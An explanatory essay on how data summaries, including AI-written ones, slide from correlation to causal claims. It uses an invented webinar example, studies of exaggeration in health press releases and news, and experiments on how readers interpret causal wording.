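# AI-written data summaries and the step from correlation to cause

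## When do data support a causal claim?

A data narrative is a prose account of what a dataset, chart or study shows, written for someone who will use it. Examples include the paragraph under a sales chart, the abstract of a medical paper and the briefing an official reads before a vote. Language models now write many of these narratives. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to produce new text on request. It also learned how people word causal statements from that text, not by running experiments, as *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out. The wording still often reflects real causes, because the people who wrote the text understood them.

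Many readers of data narratives have a decision to make and little time to check the figures. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter in which a language model summarises new clinical trials for doctors in general internal medicine, who cannot keep up with the more than 100 randomised trials that appear every day. A doctor wants to know whether a treatment works, and a manager wants to know whether a programme is worth its cost. Both are asking what effect an action would have. Trials can often answer that because they are experiments. Most of the data that firms and ministries hold does not come from experiments, but a fluent summary can easily give the impression that it does.

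### Observing and intervening

Two quantities are associated, or correlated, when knowing one helps to predict the other. To claim that one causes the other is to claim that changing the first would change the second. Sheehan and Didelez (2019), in *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, distinguish association from causation with a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed. P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome Y among those observed to have X. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone imposed X. In their example, stained fingers predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, so P(cancer|stains) is high. Scrubbing the stains off would not change the risk, so P(cancer|do(stains)) and P(cancer|do(no stains)) are equal.

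An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A firm has 1,000 customers, half of them large and half small, and 500 customers attended a webinar about its product. The contract renewal rate is 90% for large customers and 60% for small ones, whether or not they attended.

| | Attended | of whom renewed | Did not attend | of whom renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
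| Small customers | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All customers | 500 | 420 (84%) | 500 | 330 (66%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row may write, "The webinar lifts renewals by 18 points." The arithmetic is right (84 − 66 = 18), but "lifts" is an error. It means that the webinar raises the renewal rate of the same customers by 18 points, when the 18 points are a difference between two groups of customers, one mostly large and the other mostly small. In the notation, the writer has computed P(renew|attended) − P(renew|did not attend) and reported it as P(renew|do(attend)) − P(renew|do(not attend)).

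The second quantity is zero because 750 customers (450 large and 300 small), or 75% of the total, would renew whether the firm got every customer to attend the webinar or cancelled it. Attendees renewed at a higher rate, 84%, because four in five of them are large customers (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%), compared with half of all customers (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%). It would have been true to write, "Attendees renewed at 84% and other customers at 66%."

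### What else can produce the gap

Customer size is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces an association between them. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of people who own more bookshelves and have less gum disease. Wealth and education plausibly account for both, and neither a larger sample nor a repeat of the study would remove the association. A firm records customer size, so an analyst could compare large customers with large and small with small. But if the confounder were instead attentive account managers, who press their clients to attend and also settle their complaints, the bottom row of the table could look exactly the same, and the database might contain nothing to show why.

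In reverse causation, the supposed outcome influences the supposed cause. Suppose all the customers are alike in size, and 750 of them privately decide in January to renew. Customers who mean to stay have more reason to learn the product, so 420 of the 750 attend the February webinar, against 80 of the 250 who mean to leave. The report again shows renewal rates of 84% for attendees and 66% for non-attendees. The renewal contracts are dated March, so the database shows attendance before renewal. A cause must come before its effect, but as Bashir and colleagues stress, this order does not rule out other explanations.

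Selection bias comes from which cases enter the data, so it is present before any analysis begins. Suppose 75% of customers renew, whether or not they attended the webinar, but the webinar software deletes the records of 50 of the 125 attendees who left. The firm then counts 375 renewals among the 450 remaining attendees, or 83%, against 75% for everybody else. Selection bias can be harder to see in real cases. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, discuss studies that used records of police stops to look for racial discrimination in the use of force. Officers who discriminate in whom they stop will stop more people of the disfavoured group who have done nothing wrong. Those people may give officers less reason to use force, so an analysis confined to stops can understate discrimination in the use of force.

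The remaining possibility is chance, the only one of the four that more data of the same kind can rule out. If every customer has a 75% chance of renewing, the renewal rates of two groups of 25 will differ by 16 percentage points or more about one time in four. With 500 customers in each group, chance alone would produce an 18-point gap less than once in a billion tries. A very small p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance were at work) therefore rules out chance, but it does not rule out the effects of customer size, decisions made in January or deleted records.

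The same bottom row fits several causal explanations. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) explains that observed correlations normally leave a family of causal structures that fit the data equally well. Under its strict rule, a causal claim follows from the data only if it holds in every member of the family. "The webinar lifts renewals" fails that test because the webinar has no effect in several of them.

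### Why random assignment helps

If the firm instead tossed a coin for each of the 1,000 customers and put those who got heads through the webinar, about half of each group would be large, because the toss doesn't depend on size. The groups would also be similar in how many customers have account managers, and in any other trait, including those nobody thought to record. Bashir and colleagues emphasise this advantage of randomisation, that it balances unknown confounders as well as known ones. It also rules out reverse causation, since a customer's private plan to renew cannot influence the coin. Selection cannot make the groups differ at this point either, because both come from one list that the firm fixed beforehand. If the webinar had no effect, both groups would renew at about 75%.

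The balance holds only on average. By chance, one group might contain 260 large customers and the other 240, which would create a gap of just over one point. Larger samples make such gaps smaller, and standard statistical tests allow for them.

Bias can still arise after the coin toss. If the software deletes departing attendees, selection bias returns in full. If some customers with heads never attend, and the analyst compares those who attended with those who did not, customer size can again distort the result, because large customers may be better at keeping appointments. The usual remedy is to compare the groups as the coin assigned them, regardless of who attended. Bashir and colleagues note that this measures the effect of being offered the webinar, which may or may not be what the firm wanted to know.

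### Causal claims without an experiment

Nobody can randomly assign people to smoke for twenty years, and few firms will randomise their prices. Causal conclusions are still possible in such cases, but they need a substitute for randomisation. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* states that to get from observations to conclusions about the effects of an action, an analyst needs either experimental evidence or an explicit model of what causes what.

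The most common approach is adjustment, which means comparing cases that match on the confounders. It works if the analyst has measured all the confounders that matter, and measured them well, which no dataset can prove. Bailey and colleagues give an example from health research. When official advice about a habit such as taking vitamins changes, so does the mix of people who follow it, and the habit's association with good health shifts too. Adjusting for income, demographics and other health behaviour does not remove the shift, so the adjustment must be missing some trait like health-consciousness. An analyst can also adjust for too much. If the webinar worked by getting customers to use the product more, comparing only customers with equal use afterwards would hide a real effect.

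Other designs rely on variation in the world that is close to random. In a quasi-experiment, events outside the study determine who gets the treatment. A server failure that kept half of the registered customers out of the webinar would work, assuming the failure was unrelated to who they were. An instrumental variable is a factor that affects people's exposure to the supposed cause and has no other connection with the outcome. Sheehan and Didelez cite month of birth, which affects years of schooling through enrolment cut-off dates and so can be used to study how schooling affects earnings. The firm could send webinar invitations to a random half of its customers. If the invitations raise attendance substantially and both halves still renew at 75%, the webinar has little effect on renewals among customers who attend because of an invitation. That conclusion would not follow if the invitation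 also contained a discount code, because the code could affect renewals by itself.

Each of these designs depends on an assumption that researchers cannot fully check against the data. Bashir and colleagues hold that a causal claim's credibility depends mainly on whether its assumptions are plausible, and much less on the statistical method. Bailey and colleagues suggest comparing several designs that would go wrong in different ways. In *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth want researchers who use observational data to study causes to state their causal question, methods and assumptions openly. So a causal sentence about observational data is causal overstatement only when it is stronger than the study or data behind it can support, as the webinar sentence is.

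### How causal claims look in prose

The plainest causal claims use a verb such as "raises", "lifts" or "leads to". In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) classify the conclusions of medical abstracts and count these verbs as causal, along with phrases such as "contribute to" and "effective in". They also count "can" before a causal verb. That seems right, because someone who writes "webinars can raise renewals" is claiming that the effect exists, even though the wording sounds modest.

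Hedged verbs are harder to classify. "The webinar may raise renewals" still describes an effect of the webinar, but with less confidence. Wang and Yu code "may", "might" and "appear to" as correlational, citing earlier research in which general readers had trouble telling such sentences from plain statements of association. Bailey and colleagues would separate whether a writer is trying to identify a cause from how sure the writer is of having found one, but this coding merges the two. A coder who treats "may raise" as causal will count more causal claims in the same texts.

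Some linking words can be read as causal or not. "Webinar attendance is linked to renewal" is literally true of the invented firm. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, asked 47 reviewers, most of them trained in epidemiology or statistics, to rate how strongly common linking words imply a cause. They came close to consensus only on "cause". Even "associate", the standard cautious word, carried at least some causal implication for 26 of the 47. The reviewers had an interest in causal language, and other readers may see more or less causal meaning in these words. When two reviewers independently rated a whole sentence using the same written guidance, on a four-step scale from none to strong, they gave it the same score only 35% of the time.

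Small changes of grammar also matter. "Renewals were higher among attendees" describes two groups, while "higher attendance meant higher renewals" suggests that raising attendance would raise renewals. The medical term "risk factor" can also be read either way. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found it in 59 of 66 reviewed articles, sometimes meaning a known cause and sometimes a target for intervention. Intervening on a factor makes sense only if it has some causal effect.

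A statement can make a causal claim without a causal verb if it answers a "why" question. Bailey and colleagues observe that "Why are some people happier than others?" is unmistakably a causal question even though it names no cause. If a manager asks why renewals differ between customers and the reply is "Webinar attendance: 84% against 66%", the reply presents attendance as a cause. The same words under the heading "Renewal rates by attendance" would be a description.

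A recommendation can carry a causal claim even when it comes with no explanation. "Invite every customer to the next webinar", offered as a way to improve renewals, makes sense only if the webinar raises renewals. Other advice needs only a prediction, such as "Expect about a third of the customers who skipped the webinar to leave, and budget for it". The correlation is enough for that prediction as long as conditions stay the same. Haber and colleagues based their scale for recommendations on this difference, rating each one by how appropriate it would be if no causal relationship existed.

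Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, applied that scale to guidelines for treating diabetes. They call it a "causal language jump" when a text requires or expresses more causation than the text it builds on. Of 83 recommendations, 29 required stronger causation than any of the sampled supporting statements around them expressed. Some of the 29 may be sound, because the comparison covers wording and not the quality of the evidence, and several weak findings can together justify firm advice. One example is a single sentence in an American guideline, which states that pre-diabetes "is associated with" heightened cardiovascular risk and, after a "therefore", suggests screening for risk factors and treating them.

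## How often do people overstate correlations when they report research?

A writer who retells a finding for a new audience can make it sound stronger, as sometimes happened in the diabetes guidelines. Health research is a good place to study this because a finding often appears in three public texts: the scientific paper, a press release from the university or journal, and news stories based on the release. Researchers can compare the three to see where the wording changed. Their counts of these changes provide a human baseline for judging how language models handle the same material.

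### From paper to press release to news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about health-related studies. They matched each release with its paper and found 668 news stories that followed. To examine causal claims, they used the 182 releases about observational research, in which scientists record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment.

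Coders compared the main finding in the title and first two sentences of each release and news story with the abstract and discussion of the paper. They rated all three on a seven-point scale. The two lowest points were for texts that made no statement about a relationship and texts that denied one. The other five, from weakest to strongest, were "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases", as in "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A release counted as exaggerated if its wording rated higher than the paper's.

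On this measure, 60 of the 182 releases (33%) exaggerated the finding, as did 39% of the news stories. The rate was 81% among stories that followed an exaggerated release and 18% among the others.

Much the same group of researchers has repeated the study twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined releases from eight prominent journals, including the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined a later sample of releases from the original 20 universities.

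| Source of press releases | Releases that exaggerated a causal claim | News exaggerated after such a release | News exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

The pattern also holds outside Britain. Bratton and colleagues cite an independent Dutch study of 129 press releases, which found the same strong link between exaggeration in the releases and exaggeration in the news.

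Two coding choices bias the percentages in the second column in opposite directions. The coders compared each release with its paper and did not judge whether the paper's own claim was sound, so a release that repeated an overstated paper counted as accurate. This makes the rates too low. The scale makes them too high by treating a move from "associated with" to "linked to" or "might increase" as exaggeration, although readers do not consistently rank these phrases differently. Readers do see "can increase" and "increases" as stronger. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that a reanalysis of the 2011 university releases using these distinctions put the rate at 19% instead of 33%, and that the link between releases and news remained.

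The British data give little evidence that exaggeration in press releases wins news coverage. In 2011, 57% of university releases with an exaggerated causal claim led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. In the 2014–15 sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. In the Dutch study, however, releases with some form of exaggeration were about 1.5 times as likely to get into the news. Scientists help draft most university releases and approve them before they go out, so Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility for exaggeration on them.

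### Do exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news?

The gap between 81% and 18% is itself a correlation, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge. Some papers may be easy to overstate. If a study reports that wine drinkers get more cancer, a press officer and a journalist could each independently conclude that "wine causes cancer". The paper would then be a confounder, and toning down the press release would not change the news coverage.

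In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 312 health-related press releases to four groups. Nine British press offices sent in the releases shortly before publication. For one group, the researchers suggested wording that fitted the evidence, using "may" or "is associated with" for observational findings and keeping direct causal verbs for experiments. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could establish cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got an irrelevant synonym change. Press officers could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Two coders who did not know which group each release was in then read the 2,257 resulting news stories.

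The effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the wording of the release, and in 52% when they had not. This difference was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from the group that received both suggestions, where the figure was 62%, and the trial was too small to test combinations reliably. The main claims in the body of the story matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

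That is weak evidence of an effect, but it isn't good evidence against one, because the trial hardly changed the releases. Of the 144 releases assigned to a wording check, 55 already fitted the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested a new main claim for the other 59, and press officers adopted 35 of the suggestions. Most control releases were also cautious already. Among releases about observational studies, the main claim ended up suitably cautious in 91% of those assigned to the wording check and 82% of the others.

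A rough calculation shows that the trial could have detected only a small effect on the news. When Adams and colleagues sorted observational releases by their final wording instead of by random group, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, and 34% if it did not. If the release's wording caused that whole 30-point gap, a nine-point difference between the groups in the share of cautious releases would shift the news by about three points. That is close to the two points that the trial found across all its studies.

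The results for explicit caveats are more suggestive. When a press release included a statement on whether the study could establish cause and effect, about 20% of news stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when the release had no such statement. This comparison also ignores the random assignment, and the randomised comparison (15% against 10%) was not significant. Still, journalists almost never include such a statement unprompted, so when one appeared, it probably came from the release. Press releases probably influence the wording of news, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

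In the trial, attempts to make the wording more cautious did not appear to reduce news coverage. Whether or not the researchers had tried to correct the wording, 55% of releases attracted at least some news. Bratton and colleagues also describe a separate experiment in which trainee journalists judged releases that were otherwise identical. Neither a stronger causal claim nor a caveat affected which stories they picked.

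### What independent experts add

A journalist can also catch an overstatement by asking a researcher. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) gives a Dutch example in which the press release and several news stories claimed that creative jobs protect against Parkinson's disease. When a reporter from the newspaper *De Volkskrant* asked one of the researchers, the researcher replied that the causal relation might run the other way.

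Only about 7% of the British and Dutch stories in the sample included a new quote from an expert independent of the study. Of the 46 such stories whose causal claim the team could analyse, 6 exaggerated it (13%), compared with 172 of the other 612 (28%). At the 28% rate, about 13 of the 46 would have exaggerated, so the finding depends on a difference of about seven stories. Journalists who have the time or knowledge to find an independent expert may write more carefully anyway.

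Exaggeration was about as common in stories with a new quote of any kind (28%) as in stories without one (26%). Most new quotes came from the study's own authors. Bossema and colleagues note that these quotes usually summarised the findings, stressed their importance or called for more research. Few dealt with the difference between correlation and cause.

### Did press releases improve after 2014?

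The 2014 study drew wide attention among press officers, so the same researchers and their colleagues checked whether practice had changed. Bratton and colleagues compared press releases from the first half of 2014, before the study was published, with releases from the first half of 2015. They used the coarser coding, which counts only "can cause" and direct causal claims as overstatement, and left out papers that had already made such claims. The rate of overstatement fell from 28% to 13% in releases and from 30% to 20% in news stories. The drop in news stories was not statistically significant, but it was about the size one would expect if news stories partly follow releases.

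The study may not have caused the fall. The 2011 rate was 19% with similar coding, so 2014 could have been an unusually bad year, and the comparison covers only 98 releases. Bratton and colleagues also mention staff turnover and other scrutiny of health news at the time as possible causes.

The later trial also gives some support for a real change. Before the researchers suggested any changes, over 30% of the draft releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about causation, compared with under 10% of releases from the same press offices in 2014 and 2015. But those offices had volunteered for a trial about causal language and knew that researchers would read their drafts. The figures show that press officers can write cautiously under ordinary working conditions, but not that most of them now do.

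### Causal language in the papers themselves

Even a careful press officer may be working from a paper that overstates its findings. In the 2014–15 sample, Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40% of the papers on observational research already made a causal claim. Bossema and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 50 most-shared health articles on social media in 2015. Its reviewers found the language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles about them.

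Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a far larger count in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers 194,631 social science articles that used only cross-sectional data, where researchers measure everybody once. Such data usually cannot show whether the supposed cause came first. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reprints, an average of 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract. The annual rate was about 20% in 2000 and 60% in 2024.

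The team used language models because there were too many abstracts for people to read. According to the news site Silicon Canals, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled a set of examples, and the team checked its labels against those of expert coders. The team then trained BERT, a smaller and cheaper model, on the labels and ran it on the whole collection. In the check, GPT-4o was usually right when it labelled a text causal, but it missed some texts that the experts had labelled causal. The true share of articles with causal language may therefore be slightly above 46%.

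Another error may have made the count of overstated claims too high. The team searched for articles by keyword and tried to filter out stronger designs, such as studies that follow people over time. But when two team members read a sample from prestigious journals, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some causal claims in the rest may have had better support than a cross-sectional study can give. The sample is weak evidence of how often the filter failed in ordinary journals, which make up most of the collection.

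In 2024 the rate ranged from 84% in business research to 46% in sociology, with economics at 67%, psychology at 55% and political science at 53%. A changing mix of fields could therefore account for part of the rise since 2000. One journal that forbids causal claims, the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*, still had a rate of 12.9%, which may include some classifier errors.

Overstatement also occurs in the full text, where authors have more room for qualifications than in the abstract. The team matched claims in the abstracts of 100 articles with claims in the full text. All 25 articles with an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract repeated it in the body, and 11 of the 25 with purely descriptive abstracts made such a claim there. Yet most of the matched claims were associational or descriptive, and 26.8% were causal overstatements. Most sentences in an article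 counted towards the 46% may therefore be cautious.

The rate is lower in medical research, where Wang and Yu found causal claims in the conclusions of 31.7% of 91,933 abstracts from observational studies. That figure excludes conclusions that made neither a causal nor a correlational claim, and including them would lower it to about a quarter. It is not directly comparable with the social science figure, which covers titles and whole abstracts rather than only the concluding lines. Higher-ranked journals had slightly fewer causal conclusions in the medical data, but in the social science data causal language was more common above the median rank (54%) than below it (43%). Editorial rules may be one reason for the difference, since some medical journals forbid causal language in anything but a randomised trial.

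Wang and Yu found that less experienced authors and smaller teams made causal claims more often, even after adjusting for journal, topic and study design. With the same adjustments, the odds of a causal conclusion were nearly twice as high for papers from Italy as for papers from the United States. The adjustments cannot capture every difference in study quality, but habit and training probably affect how authors word their conclusions, as well as the strength of the evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* similarly attributes most overstatement in the social sciences to the wish for a clear story and to academic rewards for novelty and confidence, and only a minority of cases to bad intent.

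### When cautious verbs do not help

All these counts include only causal wording, so they miss causal claims that authors make in other ways. Haber and colleagues' reviewers, who often found some causal meaning even in "associate", also rated the main findings of 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 leading health journals. "Associate" was the most common linking word in the abstracts, at 45.7%, but the reviewers judged that 52% of the abstracts moderately or strongly implied a cause and only 14% implied none.

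In 44.5% of articles, the advice to doctors or policymakers implied more causality than the sentence that reported the finding. An author can follow a journal's rule against causal verbs and still give such advice, and someone who only counted those verbs would classify the article as cautious.

Haber and colleagues worry that vague wording lets authors hint at causes without defending the assumptions involved, so they do not conclude that authors should remove causal language more thoroughly. On this view, some of the causal sentences in the medical counts are legitimate and some of the cautious ones are evasive. The objection applies less to the social science count, which was meant to exclude the study designs that can best support a causal claim.

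### What language models inherit

If a language model is trained on abstracts, press releases and news stories like these, its training data will include many cases, often from respected journals, in which writers report a correlation and then use "increases" or "improves" a few lines later. The data will also include careful reports, so the counts alone are not enough to predict which way of writing the model will learn.

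People now ask models to summarise these same texts. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* describes AI as an increasingly common go-between for research and the people trying to understand it. A model can mislead readers without adding anything of its own. If the abstract of a study based on a single survey states that remote work "improves" morale, an accurate summary will repeat the claim. An editor who compares the summary with the abstract, as the press-release researchers compared releases with papers, will find no exaggeration. To catch the error, the editor or the model has to check the claim against the study's design.

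## Does causal wording change what readers conclude?

Causal wording in a summary, such as "remote work improves morale" based on a single survey, matters only if it changes what readers think or do. Researchers have tested this by giving people differently worded accounts of the same finding. The results look contradictory until one separates three possible effects. Wording might affect comprehension, so that a manager who reads "the webinar lifts renewals" thinks the data show an effect. It might affect belief, the manager's own view of what would happen if more customers attended. And it might affect action, such as whether the manager pays for another webinar. A manager can understand that the renewal figures don't prove that the webinar lifted renewals and still believe in webinars, after years of talking to customers who liked them.

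### One abstract in four versions

The most detailed evidence comes from Calvin Isch and colleagues, who also counted causal language in social science articles. According to Silicon Canals, they recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Each person read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals.

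Four groups, totaling 887 participants, read different versions of an abstract. The first group read the original, which used causal wording. The second read a rewrite that kept the content but used only associational language. The third read the original with a methodological label, a short note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality on its own. The fourth read the original with the label and with feedback, marked as coming from AI, about the problems of interpretation. The other 218 participants stated their beliefs about the topic before and after reading an abstract.

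| Version | Readers | Agreement that the study gave causal evidence | Readers who wrote a causal summary | Belief that changing the cause would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 216 | (baseline) | 71.3% | (baseline) |
| Associational rewrite | 240 | Lower (β = −0.3) | 49.6% | No significant difference |
| Original with label | 229 | Lower (β = −0.4) | 64.2% | No significant difference |
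| Original with label and "AI" feedback | 202 | Lower | 59.4% | No significant difference |

When asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, readers agreed less after each of the three changes. The researchers call these effects medium-sized. The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints, gives 95% confidence intervals for the estimated difference from readers of the original: −0.56 to −0.19 for the label and −0.43 to −0.07 for the rewrite. The intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not show which of the two works better on this question.

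Average agreement stayed on the "agree" side of the seven-point scale in every group, so people who had just read that a study could not establish causality tended to agree that it gave causal evidence. This is not clearly a mistake, because a correlation would be less likely to appear if there were no cause, which makes it some evidence for one. Readers who took "causal evidence" to mean "some evidence" could agree as readily as those who took it to mean "proof".

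The researchers also asked participants to summarise in their own words what the study showed, and used a language model to code the answers. The rewrite clearly did best on this measure, with about 22 percentage points fewer causal summaries than the original. The label's seven-point reduction was not statistically significant, but the label may still have had an effect, since a rough calculation for groups of this size allows for anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of two. The label with feedback produced a significant reduction, but its five-point advantage over the label alone could easily be chance.

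The difference probably arises partly because people reuse an abstract's words when they summarise it. The label leaves "increases" in the abstract for them to copy, whereas the rewrite removes it. Someone who writes "the study showed that X increases Y" may be reporting the paper's claim while doubting it. The summaries are therefore an imperfect measure of what readers understood. They are a better guide to what happens when a manager passes a finding on to a colleague, who may get the causal sentence without the label. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that summarised the same abstracts for the team, responded far more strongly to the label than people did.

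### Why beliefs hardly moved

Participants reported their beliefs indirectly, by judging whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, which is the question that the notation P(Y|do(X)) expresses. None of the three altered versions significantly changed their answers.

Reading an abstract seems to have had little influence on these beliefs, since readers' answers differed only slightly from those of people who had not yet read anything. If the original causal wording barely changed anyone's mind, a label or a rewrite had almost no effect to undo. Most graduates have views on the subjects that social scientists study, and one abstract adds little to what they already know.

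It may also be reasonable to keep believing a claim after learning that a study cannot prove it, because the study's weakness is not evidence that the claim is false. According to *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology*, students relatively often conclude that no causal relationship can exist in a correlational study. The slogan may be partly to blame, because "correlation does not mean causation" is easy to misread as "correlation means no causation". A label on a data narrative could have the same unwanted effect, but Isch and colleagues found no sign of it. Belief in the relationship did not fall significantly among people who read the label.

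The University of Pennsylvania describes the experiment more simply, saying that causal phrasing made people more likely to believe findings were causal. That matches how people answered the direct question about the study, but not how they answered the question about what would happen if someone changed the cause, which is what a decision maker needs to know.

The results on belief may not carry over to business data. A manager reading a report on an unfamiliar market has few prior views, so a causal sentence in it could influence them more than an abstract about a familiar social question would. But a manager who has run the same programme for ten years may be harder to persuade than any of these participants.

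### Do readers infer causes anyway?

Half the people who read the associational rewrite summarized it in causal terms, though it made no causal claim. If readers infer a cause on their own, careful wording might seem hardly worth the effort.

Gershman and Ullman's *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (2023) gives this objection some support. They showed Americans statements about invented things, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben", and asked whether it was more likely that the first caused the second or the reverse. Because the names were meaningless, participants could not use prior knowledge of the subject, so any consistent preference had to come from the sentence.

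With "is associated with" alone, readers' preference for which thing was the cause varied between studies. In one study, readers given invented names chose the second thing as the cause in 77% of answers, and in the next study the answers split about evenly. When the sentence also included a direction, as in "is associated with an increased risk of", readers chose the first thing as the cause in 82% to 94% of answers. This held whether the sentence mentioned risk or probability, described an increase or a decrease, or used invented names or single letters.

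Making people choose between two causal directions exaggerates how often they infer causation, so Gershman and Ullman ran a further study that added a third option, that some other factor was related to both things. For the plain association, 47% of answers still picked a causal direction. For the statements about higher or lower risk and probability, participants still favoured the first thing as the cause. But they could not give the correct answer, which is that the statement left the matter open. People can also choose "X causes Y" as the most likely of three options without believing it.

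These findings support the claim that people read causes into cautious language. They also suggest that wording matters, because two phrases that both pass as cautious produced very different answers. Most participants gave a causal reading to sentences of the form "Webinar attendance is associated with a higher chance of renewal." "Attendees renewed at 84% and other customers at 66%" may lead to fewer causal readings because it does not present attendance as acting on renewal, though Gershman and Ullman did not test sentences of that kind.

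Readers can also distinguish stronger from weaker claims when a researcher asks them to. In four experiments reported in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate or rank headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Participants put direct verbs such as "increases" highest and "can increase" next, but did not consistently separate "might cause", "linked" and "associated with". These results support the coarser coding of press releases. Changing "increases" to "is linked to" will probably change what readers understand, but changing "might increase" to "is linked to" may not.

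In the experiment by Isch and colleagues, about 50% of summaries were causal when readers saw the associational rewrite of the abstract, compared with 71% when they saw the original. About seven in ten of the causal summaries would probably have appeared even without causal wording in the abstract. The wording still affected roughly one reader in five, which is a large effect for an edit that takes the writer almost no effort. Because a model coded the summaries, the difference between the two groups is more trustworthy than either percentage, provided that the model made similar errors in both.

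### When the text explains the pattern

Data narratives often offer a reason for a correlation, as in "Attendees renewed more often, probably because the webinar showed them features they had missed." The explanation helps readers picture how attendance could lead to renewal, which the two percentages do not. But it adds no data, and in the invented firm it is false.

Myint, Leek and Jager (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, used an online data analysis course to test the effect of explaining observational data. The students had already learned the definitions of six kinds of analysis. An inferential analysis describes an association in a wider population, while a causal analysis aims to find out how changing one measurement would affect another. A quiz question described a random sample of people in which smoking and lung cancer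 were strongly related, and asked students to name the kind of analysis. The correct answer was "inferential".

About half the students, chosen at random, also read a sentence that attributed the relationship to known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, such as arsenic and benzene. In one group of 5,088 students, 31.8% of those who read the explanation called the analysis causal, compared with 16.6% of those who did not. Other students saw slightly different answer options, but the difference was about 15 percentage points in every group that could choose "causal". Repeating the experiment with fewer students in a later class produced differences of 14 to 20 points.

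The explanation also misled students who could not choose "causal". In that group, 88.2% of answers were correct without the explanation and 80.9% with it. More students chose "mechanistic", the course's term for an analysis of how one thing determines another.

Despite the paper's title, the quiz measured comprehension, not belief. Students had to classify an analysis, and most presumably already knew that smoking causes cancer. Myint and colleagues think this knowledge made the causal answer more tempting and expect a smaller effect with a less familiar example. The added sentence also stated a causal mechanism as the analysts' own view, so a student could reasonably conclude that the analysts were now making a causal claim, even though their data had not changed.

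The result is still relevant to data narratives under that second reading. Someone who takes a causal explanation as part of the analysis will overestimate what the data support, and these students made that error shortly after learning the definitions. A manager who has never taken such a course could be more likely to make it. Myint and colleagues suggest following an explanation with a warning against causal interpretation, but they did not test whether this helps.

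### Agreement with a claim

People's agreement with a statement can stay the same even when they understand that its wording has changed. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University on the supposed connection between autism and Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. A poll had found that many Americans believed Tylenol use increases the risk of autism, and news reports often described this as a belief that Tylenol causes autism. The researchers compared agreement with three phrases from the coverage, expecting it to be highest for "a mere link", lower for "increases risk" and lowest for "causes".

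Participants agreed with all three phrases at similar rates, except that people with a college degree were less likely to agree with "causes". The researchers conclude that the public does not always understand these phrases the way scientists expect.

Another explanation is that people were expressing an opinion about Tylenol. Someone convinced that the drug is dangerous could agree with every version, and someone who dismisses the idea could reject them all, even if both would rank the phrases correctly in a test of headlines. The word "mere" also complicates the comparison, because someone who believes that Tylenol causes autism might reject the statement that there is only a link. Similar rates of agreement are therefore weak evidence that people cannot tell the phrases apart, but they do suggest that changing a verb has little influence on opinions about a well-known controversy.

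The difference by education affects how widely the results of Isch and colleagues apply, because their participants were all graduates. If graduates pay more attention to causal verbs, a rewrite might have less effect on the general public than it had in that experiment. The sample is a closer match for managers and officials, many of whom have degrees. As far as the team knew, none of the participants was a practising social scientist.

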